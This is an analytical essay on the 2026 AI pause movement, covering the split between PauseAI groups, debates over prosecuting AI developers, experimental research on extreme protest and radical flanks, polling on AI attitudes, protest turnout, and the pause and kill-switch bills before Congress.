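The evidence for the last claim is mixed. *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a post apparently by Elmore, told effective altruists that they should be ashamed of their "complicity" and that their excuses filled the writer with rage. Someone replied that they had given $30,000 to PauseAI, but they credited earlier posts, one of which argues for taking AI safety to the public. At least in this case, the writer's arguments seem to have influenced the donor more than her anger did.

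Shapira supports Elmore with reservations. He wrote on LessWrong that he understands why a stranger would read her posts and think her "unhinged", and that she sometimes judges people's character without giving enough reasons. But he agrees with many of her judgements. He argues that anyone helping to build more capable AI is creating an imminent risk of killing everyone, so they are acting wrongly and people should judge them accordingly. He complains that the public associates AI researchers with prestige, when it would be more accurate to associate them with recklessness. He also says that seeing Elmore go further than anyone else lets him be blunter.

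Another commenter accepted the first steps of the argument but not the last, because people can do something terrible without being bad people if they don't know it is terrible. The commenter conceded that some people may be deceiving themselves, which is also blameworthy. But self-deception is hard for an outsider to establish, which is a good reason to judge the act before the person. Many safety researchers at AI companies think they are lowering the risk, and if they are wrong, they have made a factual error.

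PauseAI's position attracted plenty of criticism too. Several commenters thought it absurd to treat an attack on someone's character as a kind of violence. One argued that people can't cooperate unless they can say who is trustworthy. A campaign for a conditional pause, for example, has to ask whether a chief executive who promises to stop will keep the promise, and his past conduct is the best evidence. Another asked whom PauseAI wanted to bring into negotiations, and saw no need to include the companies because a treaty would bind them whether they liked it or not. A third guessed that PauseAI was not thinking of negotiations, or of people such as Altman. One commenter thought less of PauseAI because of the email and suspected that the group was trying not to upset large funders.

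Yudkowsky agreed with PauseAI's decision, though not with all of its reasons. He wrote that in its position he would be "frantic to sever ties" with the American group and would probably change the organisation's name.

Other people objected to particular things Elmore had said. One person who works on AI safety said she had harassed him and compared him to a defender of slavery over a joke about a conference. A reader who looked at the exchange replied that it did not read like a joke and that Elmore had taken it at face value. Someone else thought the real fault was inaccuracy. This reader argued that a campaigner who keeps exaggerating the risks of current AI should describe them accurately rather than stop talking about them, and that the same applies to judgements of character.

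Organisations could give both sides most of what they want by reporting what companies and their leaders have done, such as promises they made and later dropped, and leaving judgments about character to individuals. A group's members don't share a single view of whether Dario Amodei is honest, and once the group announces one, many will repeat it as a party line. One commenter says Elmore presents her personal attacks as the organisation's position, which would make it difficult to separate the two.

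#### Trials for AI developers?

The argument became fiercer over whether AI developers should be punished. In her essay *Holly's basilisk*, Elmore imagined a disaster bad enough to persuade the world to stop AI development but small enough to survive. She asked what would then happen to the people responsible. She expected them to argue that they had broken no law, and compared this with the defence of Nazi leaders at the Nuremberg trials. Shapira says he increasingly agrees with her case for sending AI developers to jail.

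Some readers saw this as a call for state violence. Others answered that societies use criminal trials in place of violence, and that most people would expect courts to deal with anyone who built a machine that might kill everybody. A supporter of prosecutions wanted them only under existing laws, such as those against reckless endangerment. But the comparison with Nuremberg suggests retroactive punishment to many people, because judges there convicted some defendants of offences that no court had recognised before. The American constitution forbids punishing people under laws passed after the act.

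The most practical objection came from a commenter who drew on the strategists Sun Tzu and Thomas Schelling to argue that opponents who believe losing means prison will fight to the end, so campaigners should leave them a way to retreat. An engineer who might quit an AI company and speak out has less reason to do so if campaigners plan to prosecute former staff as well. Another reader worried about losing help from people who stay at the companies. A safety researcher there could write a paper that PauseAI shows to politicians, but not if PauseAI's allies have promised to put the researcher on trial.

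Elmore could reply that fear of a future court might also persuade people to leave now, before they have more to answer for. The threat would work better if she promised leniency to those who quit, because otherwise it also applies to them.

### What experiments say about extreme protest

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff tested the effect of extreme protest, which they defined as actions that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. They ran six experiments, three of them preregistered (with the plan of analysis fixed in advance). Participants read about or watched either moderate protests or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The protesters' causes included animal rights, opposition to Trump and opposition to abortion.

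People who saw the extreme protests supported the movement less in every experiment, and in five of the six they also supported its central cause less. The effect was largely the same whatever a person's politics or earlier opinion of the issue. The three researchers traced the effect to a sequence in which observers judged the action immoral, felt less emotional connection to the protesters, stopped seeing them as people like themselves, and so withdrew support. The dilemma in the title arises because the same actions can also attract publicity and put pressure on institutions. The experiments did not measure those effects.

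Stop AI's blockades fit the definition, and an arson attack would fit it far better. The hunger strikes don't fit well because the person harmed is the protester. Elmore's posts also fit poorly because they disrupt nothing, though observers might well judge them cruel, and a moral judgement is the first step in the chain. Readers can therefore apply the study to Stop AI with some confidence, but to the dispute between the two PauseAIs only by analogy.

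### Can radicals help moderates?

A radical group might damage its own reputation and still help the moderates in its movement. The radical flank effect is the increase or decrease in support for a movement's moderates caused by its most radical members. A group that hands out leaflets may look reasonable next to people who chain doors shut, but the public may also blame the whole movement for what its most extreme members do.

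Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg compared these possibilities in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and a preregistered one about climate change. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group. The experiments varied whether the other group in the movement had radical or moderate tactics, and whether it had a radical or moderate agenda.

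The moderate group gained support when the other group used radical tactics, such as violence or property destruction. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect. The researchers' explanation is that the moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, so people identified with it more, although the group itself had not changed.

The experiments give little support to many commenters' assumption that an extreme demand, such as jailing AI developers or banning superintelligence for ever, makes a pause look like a compromise. They suggest that moderates gain from radicals' bad behaviour rather than from their extreme demands. A harsh post about a researcher is neither property damage nor a policy demand, so these findings may not apply to it. One LessWrong commenter suspected that this kind of condemnation had not been very effective in animal advocacy, but admitted having much less experience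 in that field than Elmore.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). In November 2022 members of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week disrupting traffic on the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate group, rose from about 50% to about 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

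The three-point change is small, and the survey had no comparison group of people who went through the same two weeks without the protest. People who were already becoming more worried about the climate might, for that reason, have both noticed Just Stop Oil more and warmed to Friends of the Earth. Interviewing the same people twice makes a change of this size easier to detect than running two separate polls, but it doesn't show what caused it.

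The three studies are compatible, since a disruptive group can lose support while a moderate one gains it. None of them shows whether the movement as a whole gains or loses support. In the 2020 experiments, people usually turned against the cause as well as the group, which matters here because Stop AI and PauseAI share much of their cause. The three studies also share several authors, so replications by other researchers would be useful.

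### Two groups called PauseAI

All of this depends on the public telling the groups apart. Few people would confuse Friends of the Earth with Just Stop Oil, and participants in the online experiments had just read a description of each group. But Stop AI and PauseAI have similar names, and after the attack on Altman's home, journalists asked about both together, although neither was involved.

People who follow the subject closely also confuse PauseAI with Stop AI. One EA Forum user criticised PauseAI for disrupting a talk at an effective altruism conference, where protesters had reportedly called the head of an organisation a murderer. The user corrected the comment after checking with a friend and learning that the protesters were from Stop AI. Elmore replied that Stop AI's founders had practically stolen her group's name after she expelled them.

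The two PauseAIs are even harder to tell apart. A supporter in Britain wrote on LessWrong that they had hesitated to join the local chapter because they thought PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach. Another person had disliked PauseAI for about a year because of things the American group did. These are a handful of comments from people who chose to speak up, but in them the more confrontational organisation put people off the gentler one, which is the opposite of a contrast effect.

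Confusion between the groups could reverse the benefit. As a hypothetical example, suppose another group's blockade raises support for PauseAI by 3 points among people who know that PauseAI wasn't involved, and lowers it by 6 points among people who think it was. If a quarter of the public confuses the groups, support for PauseAI rises by 0.75 points on average. If a third does, the gain and loss cancel out. If half does, support falls by 1.5 points.

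Most of the public has probably never heard of either group, so any help or harm to the cause is smaller. By contrast, Just Stop Oil was famous in Britain by the end of 2022. If one person in twenty has heard of Stop AI, a 3-point gain among them adds 0.15 points across the whole population. For now, the people most likely to know all three organisations are journalists, politicians' staff, AI researchers and potential volunteers. No experiment has tested how these people react, and they may matter more to a small campaign than the average voter does.

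PauseAI US seems moderate compared with Stop AI but radical compared with PauseAI. A congressional aide who meets its volunteers sees constituents with a policy proposal, and the contrast with Stop AI may help them. But an AI safety researcher who reads its director's posts sees someone who calls colleagues sellouts, and may decide to have nothing to do with anyone who uses the word "pause".

Shapira credits Elmore with helping to shift the Overton window, and that may be true. But when they discussed why congressional offices had suddenly become interested in September 2026, both pointed to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, one of the companies that Elmore says no serious person can join. Coxon's warning carried weight partly because he had worked there, so a campaign that wants more resignations like his has a reason to keep talking to people who still work at these companies.

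A new name for PauseAI would make the groups easier to distinguish, as Yudkowsky suggested. But PauseAI would lose the recognition it has built since 2023, and some readers thought the change would reward PauseAI US for behaviour that PauseAI condemns. Another proposal was for Elmore to hand over the PauseAI US brand and start a separate organisation with a more combative name. Neither had happened by November 2026, when PauseAI's British chapter marched through London under the existing name.

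## Does the public agree, and why do so few join?

Most people have probably never heard of PauseAI, but many share its worry about the speed of AI development. In October 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, published a poll of American adults in which 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). When PauseAI's British chapter marched through London the next month, the highest available estimate of the crowd was about a thousand.

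### What are people agreeing to?

In September 2026, most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and they were optimistic about scientific advances in AI. This suggests that most Americans share PauseAI's concern about the pace of AI development but may not support a pause.

Opposition is stronger when the question is about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults with its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute was campaigning for that position. A year later, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent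 systems. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports the highest figure.

British opinion looked similar three years earlier. In a 2023 YouGov poll run with ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, 60% endorsed a global ban on AI smarter than humans, according to Campaign for AI Safety (2023), another advocacy group.

Two other American polls from October 2026 asked about AI more generally. In one by ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos, 57% said AI was bad for society (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). For the other, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), the University of Georgia telephoned 1,000 likely Georgia voters, and nearly seven in ten wanted the government to do more to regulate AI.

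| Date | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% "too fast" | Ortutay and Sanders |
| September 2026 | Americans | Slowing or stopping development | Most would slow it, not stop it | CBS News |
| October 2026 | Americans on an Ipsos panel | AI's effect on society | 57% bad, 42% good | The Pulse of NH |
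| 7–15 October 2026 | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | More government regulation, rather than companies regulating themselves | Nearly 70% in favour | Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| October 2026 | US voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | Over half opposed | Mousicos |
| September 2026 | US voters | The Sanders–Casar bill | 68% in favour | Common Dreams |
| Autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe, or never | Future of Life Institute |
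| 2023 | People in Britain | Global ban on AI smarter than humans | 60% in favour | Campaign for AI Safety |

These polls differ in date, population and wording, so wording can't explain every difference between them. The British poll allows a closer comparison because the same people answered both questions. In that poll, 74% thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities, but support for a ban meant to achieve this was 14 points lower.

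Some of the questions combine different opinions. The Sanders–Casar bill contains both a permanent ban and a temporary pause, but a voter who likes only one of them still has to give a single answer. The 64% in the Future of Life Institute's survey includes people who would allow superhuman AI once it is safe and people who would never allow it. In Georgia, respondents chose between more government regulation and letting companies regulate themselves, and few people say they trust any industry to do that. Alvanetta Alexander, a nurse who uses AI in her work, told the newspaper that companies left to regulate themselves have largely done so "toward their own interest".

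#### China and cures

President Trump opposes slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage. This argument seems to have limited appeal. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

But people rated the two goals separately. If 80% rated human control highly and 45% rated competition with China highly, at least 25% of adults rated both highly. Those people would have to choose between the goals if asked whether the United States should pause even if China might not, and support for a pause could fall a long way. Asking about a treaty that also binds China would avoid most of that conflict, and PauseAI wants a treaty rather than a unilateral pause.

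Mentioning medicine would probably lower support too, given the optimism about science that CBS News found. But such a question could easily mislead, because PauseAI's proposal exempts narrow medical systems. The best way to measure either effect is to split one sample at random and ask both halves the same question about a pause, adding a sentence about China or new medicines for only one half.

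### How much do voters care?

An opinion's salience is how much it matters to the person who holds it, compared with their other concerns. A voter can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, yet rarely think about AI and vote based on food prices.

Eight in ten people want human control of AI, but this does not show that AI is highly salient, because respondents could give every goal the top rating. Most also rated protecting workers, limiting environmental harm and growing the economy as highly important. Pollsters can measure salience better with an open question about the most important problem facing the country, since people then have to think of AI themselves.

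Some indirect signs suggest that AI decided few votes in 2026. Few Americans thought either main party was better at handling it, so voters worried about AI had no obvious party to choose. The technology industry's super PAC had advertised on immigration rather than AI.

Data centres are the exception, and Ortutay and Sanders report that they became prominent in major races before the November elections. About two-thirds of Americans in the ABC poll opposed new ones, and even more opposed building them in their own communities. In Georgia 61% opposed more of them, including 79% of Democrats but only 47% of Republicans. Opponents there mentioned the environment, nearby residents' quality of life, and water and electricity use. These concerns don't depend on whether the next AI model is dangerous, so politicians can't easily count these voters as supporters of an AI pause.

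### Why don't they march?

Britain has about 55 million adults. If 60% of them still favour a ban on smarter-than-human AI, that is 33 million people, and a march of a thousand includes one in 33,000 of those supporters.

Most people who support any cause in polls don't march for it, so it is better to compare PauseAI's November march with another march than with polls. In March 2026 a protest against the far right filled much of central London. The organisers claimed half a million people, while the police's first estimate was more than 50,000, according to Dnews' *Λονδίνο*, a Greek news report. Even the police figure is fifty times the highest estimate for PauseAI's march. The main question is why AI draws so many fewer marchers than other causes.

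#### The free-rider problem

If a movement wins a pause, everyone benefits, including people who stayed at home. Someone who cares only about their own safety can therefore leave the marching to others. This is the free-rider problem. Suppose that one extra marcher raises the chance of a pause by one in ten million, and that a pause would lower everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by ten percentage points. Marching then improves the marcher's own chance of survival by one in 100 million, which hardly justifies giving up an afternoon. But the same improvement for 8 billion people would save 80 lives on average.

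On these figures, marching makes little sense for a selfish person but a lot of sense for someone who cares equally about strangers. That may be one reason effective altruists such as Holly Elmore were among the first to organise. But people who oppose the far right could also leave marching to others, and tens of thousands of them marched anyway. The free-rider problem helps explain why fewer people march for a cause than support it in polls, but not why AI marches are smaller than others.

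The explanation that people doubt protest works has the same weakness, unless they think AI is unusually hard to stop. They may well think so, since the companies have enormous sums of money and Trump has called the fear of AI a hoax. But these polls measured what people want, not what they think a march could achieve.

#### A distant harm

The Waging Nonviolence essay *Where is the AI safety movement?*, by the research group Social Change Lab, gives reasons more specific to AI. The group argues that the risks often feel too abstract or distant, and that a future in which machines surpass people is hard to imagine, "literally and emotionally".

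The ABC poll fits this explanation. It asked about five possible harms, and extinction worried the fewest people.

| Possible result of AI's growth | Americans who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

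A third of the country, including 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats, sees a high risk of extinction from AI. But twice as many say AI is developing too fast, so many of those who want it to slow down must have other reasons. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on his local motorway day and night. A union could organise drivers around that fear more easily than PauseAI could organise them around superintelligence.

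#### People like using it

The same researchers think most people are more infatuated with AI than afraid of it. Julie Durham, a 60-year-old Republican in Georgia, jokingly calls ChatGPT her boyfriend and uses it to plan a trip abroad. But she worries about where her personal information goes and wants government and companies to be accountable.

Her position is common. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 50% said it was good for them personally, so at least 7% must have said both. Enjoying a chatbot might make someone less angry and so less likely to march, but this can explain only part of the low turnout, because almost none of the 49% who said AI was bad for them personally marched either.

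#### Few people have been asked

Few people may also join because the campaign is too small to reach most of those who agree with it. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller (2026) estimates that about 20 volunteers give the British chapter more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and that perhaps 100 people reliably come to events. The chapter spends around £100,000 a year. Miller says that attendance at a protest always depends strongly on how much work goes into organising it. He was busy before the February 2025 protest, which was unusually small.

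Far more people responded when the publicity came from news coverage. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that tens of thousands signed up to the campaign within days in September 2026. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 681 people who volunteered in one week that month, unless most of the tens of thousands did something easier, such as signing a petition. Either way, only a small fraction of those who signed up can have marched in November.

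AI seems to draw fewer people than other causes mainly because the public gives it low priority and the harm is distant, and a lack of organisers reduces turnout further. Surveys could test this by asking people who favour a pause whether they had heard of a march, whether anyone had invited them, and why they didn't go.

### Does attendance double every seven months?

PauseAI's British chapter expects its protests to keep doubling in size about every seven months, narrowing the gap between opinion and turnout. Miller calls the growth "(very) roughly exponential". The only people at the first protest, held outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, were Miller and the organiser, Alistair Stewart.

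A commenter named Michael, who wanted the group to get its funding, questioned the claim. He estimated that four protests between November 2023 and February 2026 drew about 20, 20, 40 and 150 people who came specifically for a pause. The last figure excludes the half of that February's 300 marchers attributed to Pull the Plug.

The doubling time depends heavily on that choice. Growth from 20 to 300 in 28 months means doubling every 7.2 months, almost exactly what Miller claimed, while growth to 150 means doubling every 9.6 months. Starting with the two people at the first protest would shorten the doubling time to around four months.

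Miller accepted most of the criticism and said he had not meant seven months as a precise number. He thought 150 was a little low, since many marchers supported both groups, but he also called 300 highly uncertain because nobody could see the whole crowd at once. Registrations give his claim some independent support. They doubled in roughly seven months, from more than 100 for PauseAI's protest in June 2025 to 227 for its part of the February march.

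#### The November march

The march of 21 November 2026 was the next real test of the trend, which predicted a little over 700 people.

*London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (News, 2026) reports that "hundreds" walked from near the BBC's offices to Downing Street, and *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* (Yeni Şafak) uses the same word. The only more precise estimate, about 1,000 people, most of them young, comes from a correspondent for the Russian state news agency TASS. Another Russian outlet, Подмосковье сегодня, relayed it in *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*. A crowd of 900 would fit all three accounts.

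February's march is also an awkward starting point for measuring growth because it was held jointly. Pull the Plug arranged a separate march for 5 December, according to its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, so some of its supporters probably skipped November's. The table shows how much the doubling time depends on both counts.

| People in November | Doubling time if February's figure is 300 | Doubling time if February's figure is 150 |
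|---|---|---|
| 300 | No growth | 8.7 months |
| 500 | 12 months | 5 months |
| 700 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 5 months | 3 months |

These reports are compatible with almost any growth rate from zero to a doubling every three months. The protests have clearly grown since 2023, and a crowd of 1,000 would meet Miller's goal of at least doubling the February march. But a few rough counts can't establish a steady rate, especially when the organisers worked harder on some protests than on others and the November march followed months of alarming news.

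#### Why would growth be exponential?

Miller argues that people need different amounts of evidence before they worry about superhuman AI. He pictures these amounts as a bell curve, with a few people worrying early, most in the middle, and a few holding out. As AI improves, more people see enough evidence to become concerned. In Granovetter's model, by contrast, people wait for others to act rather than for evidence.

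Under a bell curve, if the evidence builds up at a steady pace, each doubling of the movement should take longer than the last. Moving from one person in 30,000 to two requires a shift of about 0.17 standard deviations (the usual measure of a bell curve's width), while moving from 16% of the population to 32% requires about 0.52, three times as far. Growth should therefore slow down unless AI improves quickly enough to compensate.

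In polls, a majority of Americans already say AI is moving too fast, and a third see a high risk of extinction, so a lack of worried people can't explain why the marches are small. Miller recognises that concern doesn't automatically lead people to act, and sees his group's job as organising them to do so.

Even if attendance at London marches reliably doubled every seven months, a mass movement would take years to build. Starting from 300 people in February 2026, attendance would reach about 10,000 in early 2029 and a million only around the end of 2032. PauseAI's leaders fear that superintelligence could arrive well before then, so their hopes of a million-person march depend on a sudden event.

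### Was the summer of 2026 a flashpoint?

In the summer of 2025, the compiler of a regular round-up of AI protests guessed that there was about a 33% chance that, within two years, some event would make millions of people worldwide angry enough to join protests against AI. The compiler thought the most likely causes were mass job losses or a badly managed government surveillance scheme, with existential risk less likely. The ABC poll supports that order, since twice as many Americans see a high risk of job losses as of extinction.

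Miller describes a similar scenario in which PauseAI announces a protest after a serious but survivable AI disaster, a million people march in Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations for a pause. Michael put the chance of a large enough warning at 10%, while Miller guessed 30% but was very uncertain.

The summer of 2026 was not a flashpoint by the forecast's standard. Sign-ups rose after the break-in at Hugging Face, but the protests that followed drew thousands of people at most, according to the available counts. The forecast's deadline is the summer of 2027, so it could still come true.

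Social Change Lab uses a looser idea, the trigger event, which mostly amplifies an existing movement, as the murder of George Floyd did for Black Lives Matter. The incidents of 2026 did that on a small scale. Their best-known victim was a technology company that most people had never used, and they were unlike the researchers' examples of what might trigger a movement against AI, such as an autonomous weapon going disastrously wrong, sudden mass unemployment, or a data breach exposing millions of people.

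An attack on a public service could affect people more directly. In the week after the November march in London, hackers attacked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told parliament that AI tools had enabled the attack and warned that the world was at a "tipping point", according to Digital Journal's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). It is too early to know whether the attack will bring more people to the next march.

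## Has the campaign changed what companies and governments do?

By December 2026 no government had paused frontier AI development, and no leading developer had promised to stop if the others did. But both chambers of Congress had a bill before them that would impose a pause, the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower progress, and OpenAI had twice halted some of its own training. Campaigners had asked for things like these since 2023. It is hard to say how much they contributed, because the AI failures of 2026 alarmed executives and politicians who may have had no contact with the campaign.

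The evidence to look for depends on how a campaign works. If lobbying works, a politician or company should do something specific soon after campaigners ask for it, and ideally say why. If campaigners shift the Overton window, politicians should start to back proposals they used to avoid, and the change should begin before any dramatic event that could otherwise explain it. If protesters influence the staff of AI companies, some of the people who resign or speak out should mention the protesters.

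### Meetings, calls and letters

PauseAI US tells donors that it has held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails. These figures measure effort, and 5,000 messages is not many for Congress, since it averages about nine for each of the 535 members over the group's whole history. By comparison, one policymaker told a PauseAI lobbyist that ten letters in one week would shift their position.

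A group with few callers can have more effect by concentrating them on one vote. PauseAI US says that 500 of its calls went toward "successfully preventing AI regulation preemption", meaning a federal law that would override the states' own AI laws. That is enough to give fifty offices ten calls each. If the group means the July 2025 attempt, though, its callers can take only a small share of the credit. The Senate rejected that attempt 99 to 1, so no single senator's vote was decisive, and many state officials had also opposed it.

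PauseAI's British chapter has a better claim to have changed what a company does. In August 2025 it published an open letter, signed by 63 British politicians, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the voluntary safety commitments Google had signed at the 2024 Seoul summit. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first letting the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test it. Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments, but a couple of months later it gave the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release.

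Google's behaviour changed soon after the letter made a specific complaint against it, as one would expect if the lobbying had worked, but the letter may not have been the cause. Google does not appear to have said that the letter changed its plans. TIME magazine had also reported the missing test, and the institute had its own reasons to ask for earlier access. Still, a company has more reason to cooperate when it knows dozens of politicians are watching, and PauseAI had organised those politicians. The result was a safety test, which is much less than a pause.

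In December 2025 the chapter also proposed and helped to organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall. It sent a memo to every MP beforehand and drafted some of the speeches, and several signatories of the letter to Google spoke. Westminster Hall debates don't bind the government. The chapter has since worked on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, which would make sure the AI Security Institute hears about attacks that use AI in new ways, and on a law that would make developers liable for harm. Although the chapter wants to halt frontier AI, it has spent much of its time in Parliament on measures that would let development continue, because it thinks Parliament might pass those.

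### A pause reaches Congress

The Sanders–Casar bill is the clearest sign that the demand for a pause has entered formal politics. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), Bernie Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September and Greg Casar in the House a day later. The bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning an advanced AI system, or from releasing one that is not yet public. A system generally counts as advanced if its training took at least 10^25 operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules.

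That condition gives the president a lot of control over how long the pause lasts. A president could shorten it by quickly filling the posts with people who would write permissive rules, or prolong it by leaving a few posts empty.

The bill's threshold of 10^25 operations also appears in PauseAI's proposal, but this is weak evidence of PauseAI's influence. The European Union's AI Act uses the same number to identify general models that may pose systemic risks, and the bill's drafters could have taken it from that much better-known source.

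Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Both versions went to committees and had not come to a vote by November. The bill will expire if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January, but Sanders intends to revive it in the new one, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that Democrats will then control both chambers and that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause to be one of their first priorities. Even if her whole party agreed, President Trump could veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

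Several rival bills would give officials or companies the means to stop particular systems without pausing the whole field. The Frontier Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, also bipartisan, would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). None of the Senate's bills had a timetable when *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) surveyed them that week.

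Sanders and Casar announced their plan on 3 September, before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became public and before any chief executive joined the calls to slow down, so neither can have prompted it. The break-in at Hugging Face had happened in July, and the sponsors of another bill, on controlling AI agents, cited it as an example of the danger. Sanders had also been campaigning against the AI industry on other grounds. In June he proposed a one-time tax on the largest AI companies' stock, and earlier in the year he had joined a proposal for a moratorium on new data centres.

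### Has the Overton window moved?

PauseAI US expects to do most of its good by moving the Overton window, even if it never gets a treaty. It tells donors that it leads with a big demand, and that the world would still be better off if it fell short and got strong regulation instead. The experiments on radical flanks give this idea little support, because an extreme demand alone did not make moderates more popular. But members of Congress may react differently from the online participants. A senator may find compulsory audits easier to accept knowing that a colleague wants to send AI executives to prison for up to 20 years.

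The range of respectable opinion has widened. In 2023 it was hard to name a legislator in a major country who supported pausing AI, but three years later a bill before Congress included a pause. Boston 25 News reported that possible 2028 presidential candidates had rushed out AI plans by September. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered his state to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. As Boston 25 News describes them, neither plan includes a pause.

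Yet most of the visible change came after the summer's incidents, so it is weak evidence of the campaign's influence. PauseAI's own chief executive, Fournes, dates the change the same way. In his September 2026 post *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, he wrote that the window is "as wide open as it is likely to get" because of events since Coxon resigned. He told people in AI safety to drop their other work for a few days and brief journalists and politicians, who wanted to speak about AI but knew they lacked the technical knowledge.

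His post suggests a more modest role for campaigners, who can have a demand ready when something else opens the window, even if they can't open it themselves. Fournes called for Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, and for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, to convene a summit to write one. Trump met Xi twice in the following ten weeks without agreeing to a pause. Burnham does not appear to have called a summit.

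Some of the new support for restricting AI has little to do with frontier models. Landes reports that American communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres in November and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Voters were mainly worried about local electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. These restrictions are among the few binding limits placed on the AI industry in 2026.

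### "Pace" and "pause"

The AI industry's preferred word in 2026 was "pace". The employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for tools that would let the world slow automated AI research if necessary. Dario Amodei's 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and urged companies to slow down. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its speed, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for others to do so. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, a consensus that WLRN calls rare.

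Pacing development means letting AI become more capable, but more slowly. Sanders wants a pause instead. When he introduced his bill, he said that a driver heading for a cliff should "hit the brakes" rather than just slow down, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

Slowing AI development or pausing it can give researchers more time. Suppose AI will reach a dangerous level in two years at today's speed, and researchers need five years to learn how to control it. Halving the speed gives them four years, which is not enough. Cutting it to 40% gives them five, and so does a three-year pause followed by a return to full speed. Slowing down lets researchers study each new model as it arrives, but it works only if somebody knows in advance roughly how far away the danger is and how long the research will take. A pause that lasts until researchers can demonstrate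 control doesn't require that knowledge, provided it begins before AI becomes dangerous.

#### A ceiling on capability

In November OpenAI's leaders put forward an idea between the two. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed a common limit on capability until they can monitor their models better, according to Exame's Brazilian report *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then called for a series of limits, with safeguards required before each step up, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer that reaches a limit before its safeguards are ready has to stop until they are, much like in the pause PauseAI wants. But PauseAI wants the limit to apply now, under a treaty, while OpenAI's leaders want companies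 to agree on one they have not yet reached.

Pachocki suggests perplexity as one measure of capability. It describes how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. Developers usually give its logarithm, the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token *i*), and perplexity = e^loss

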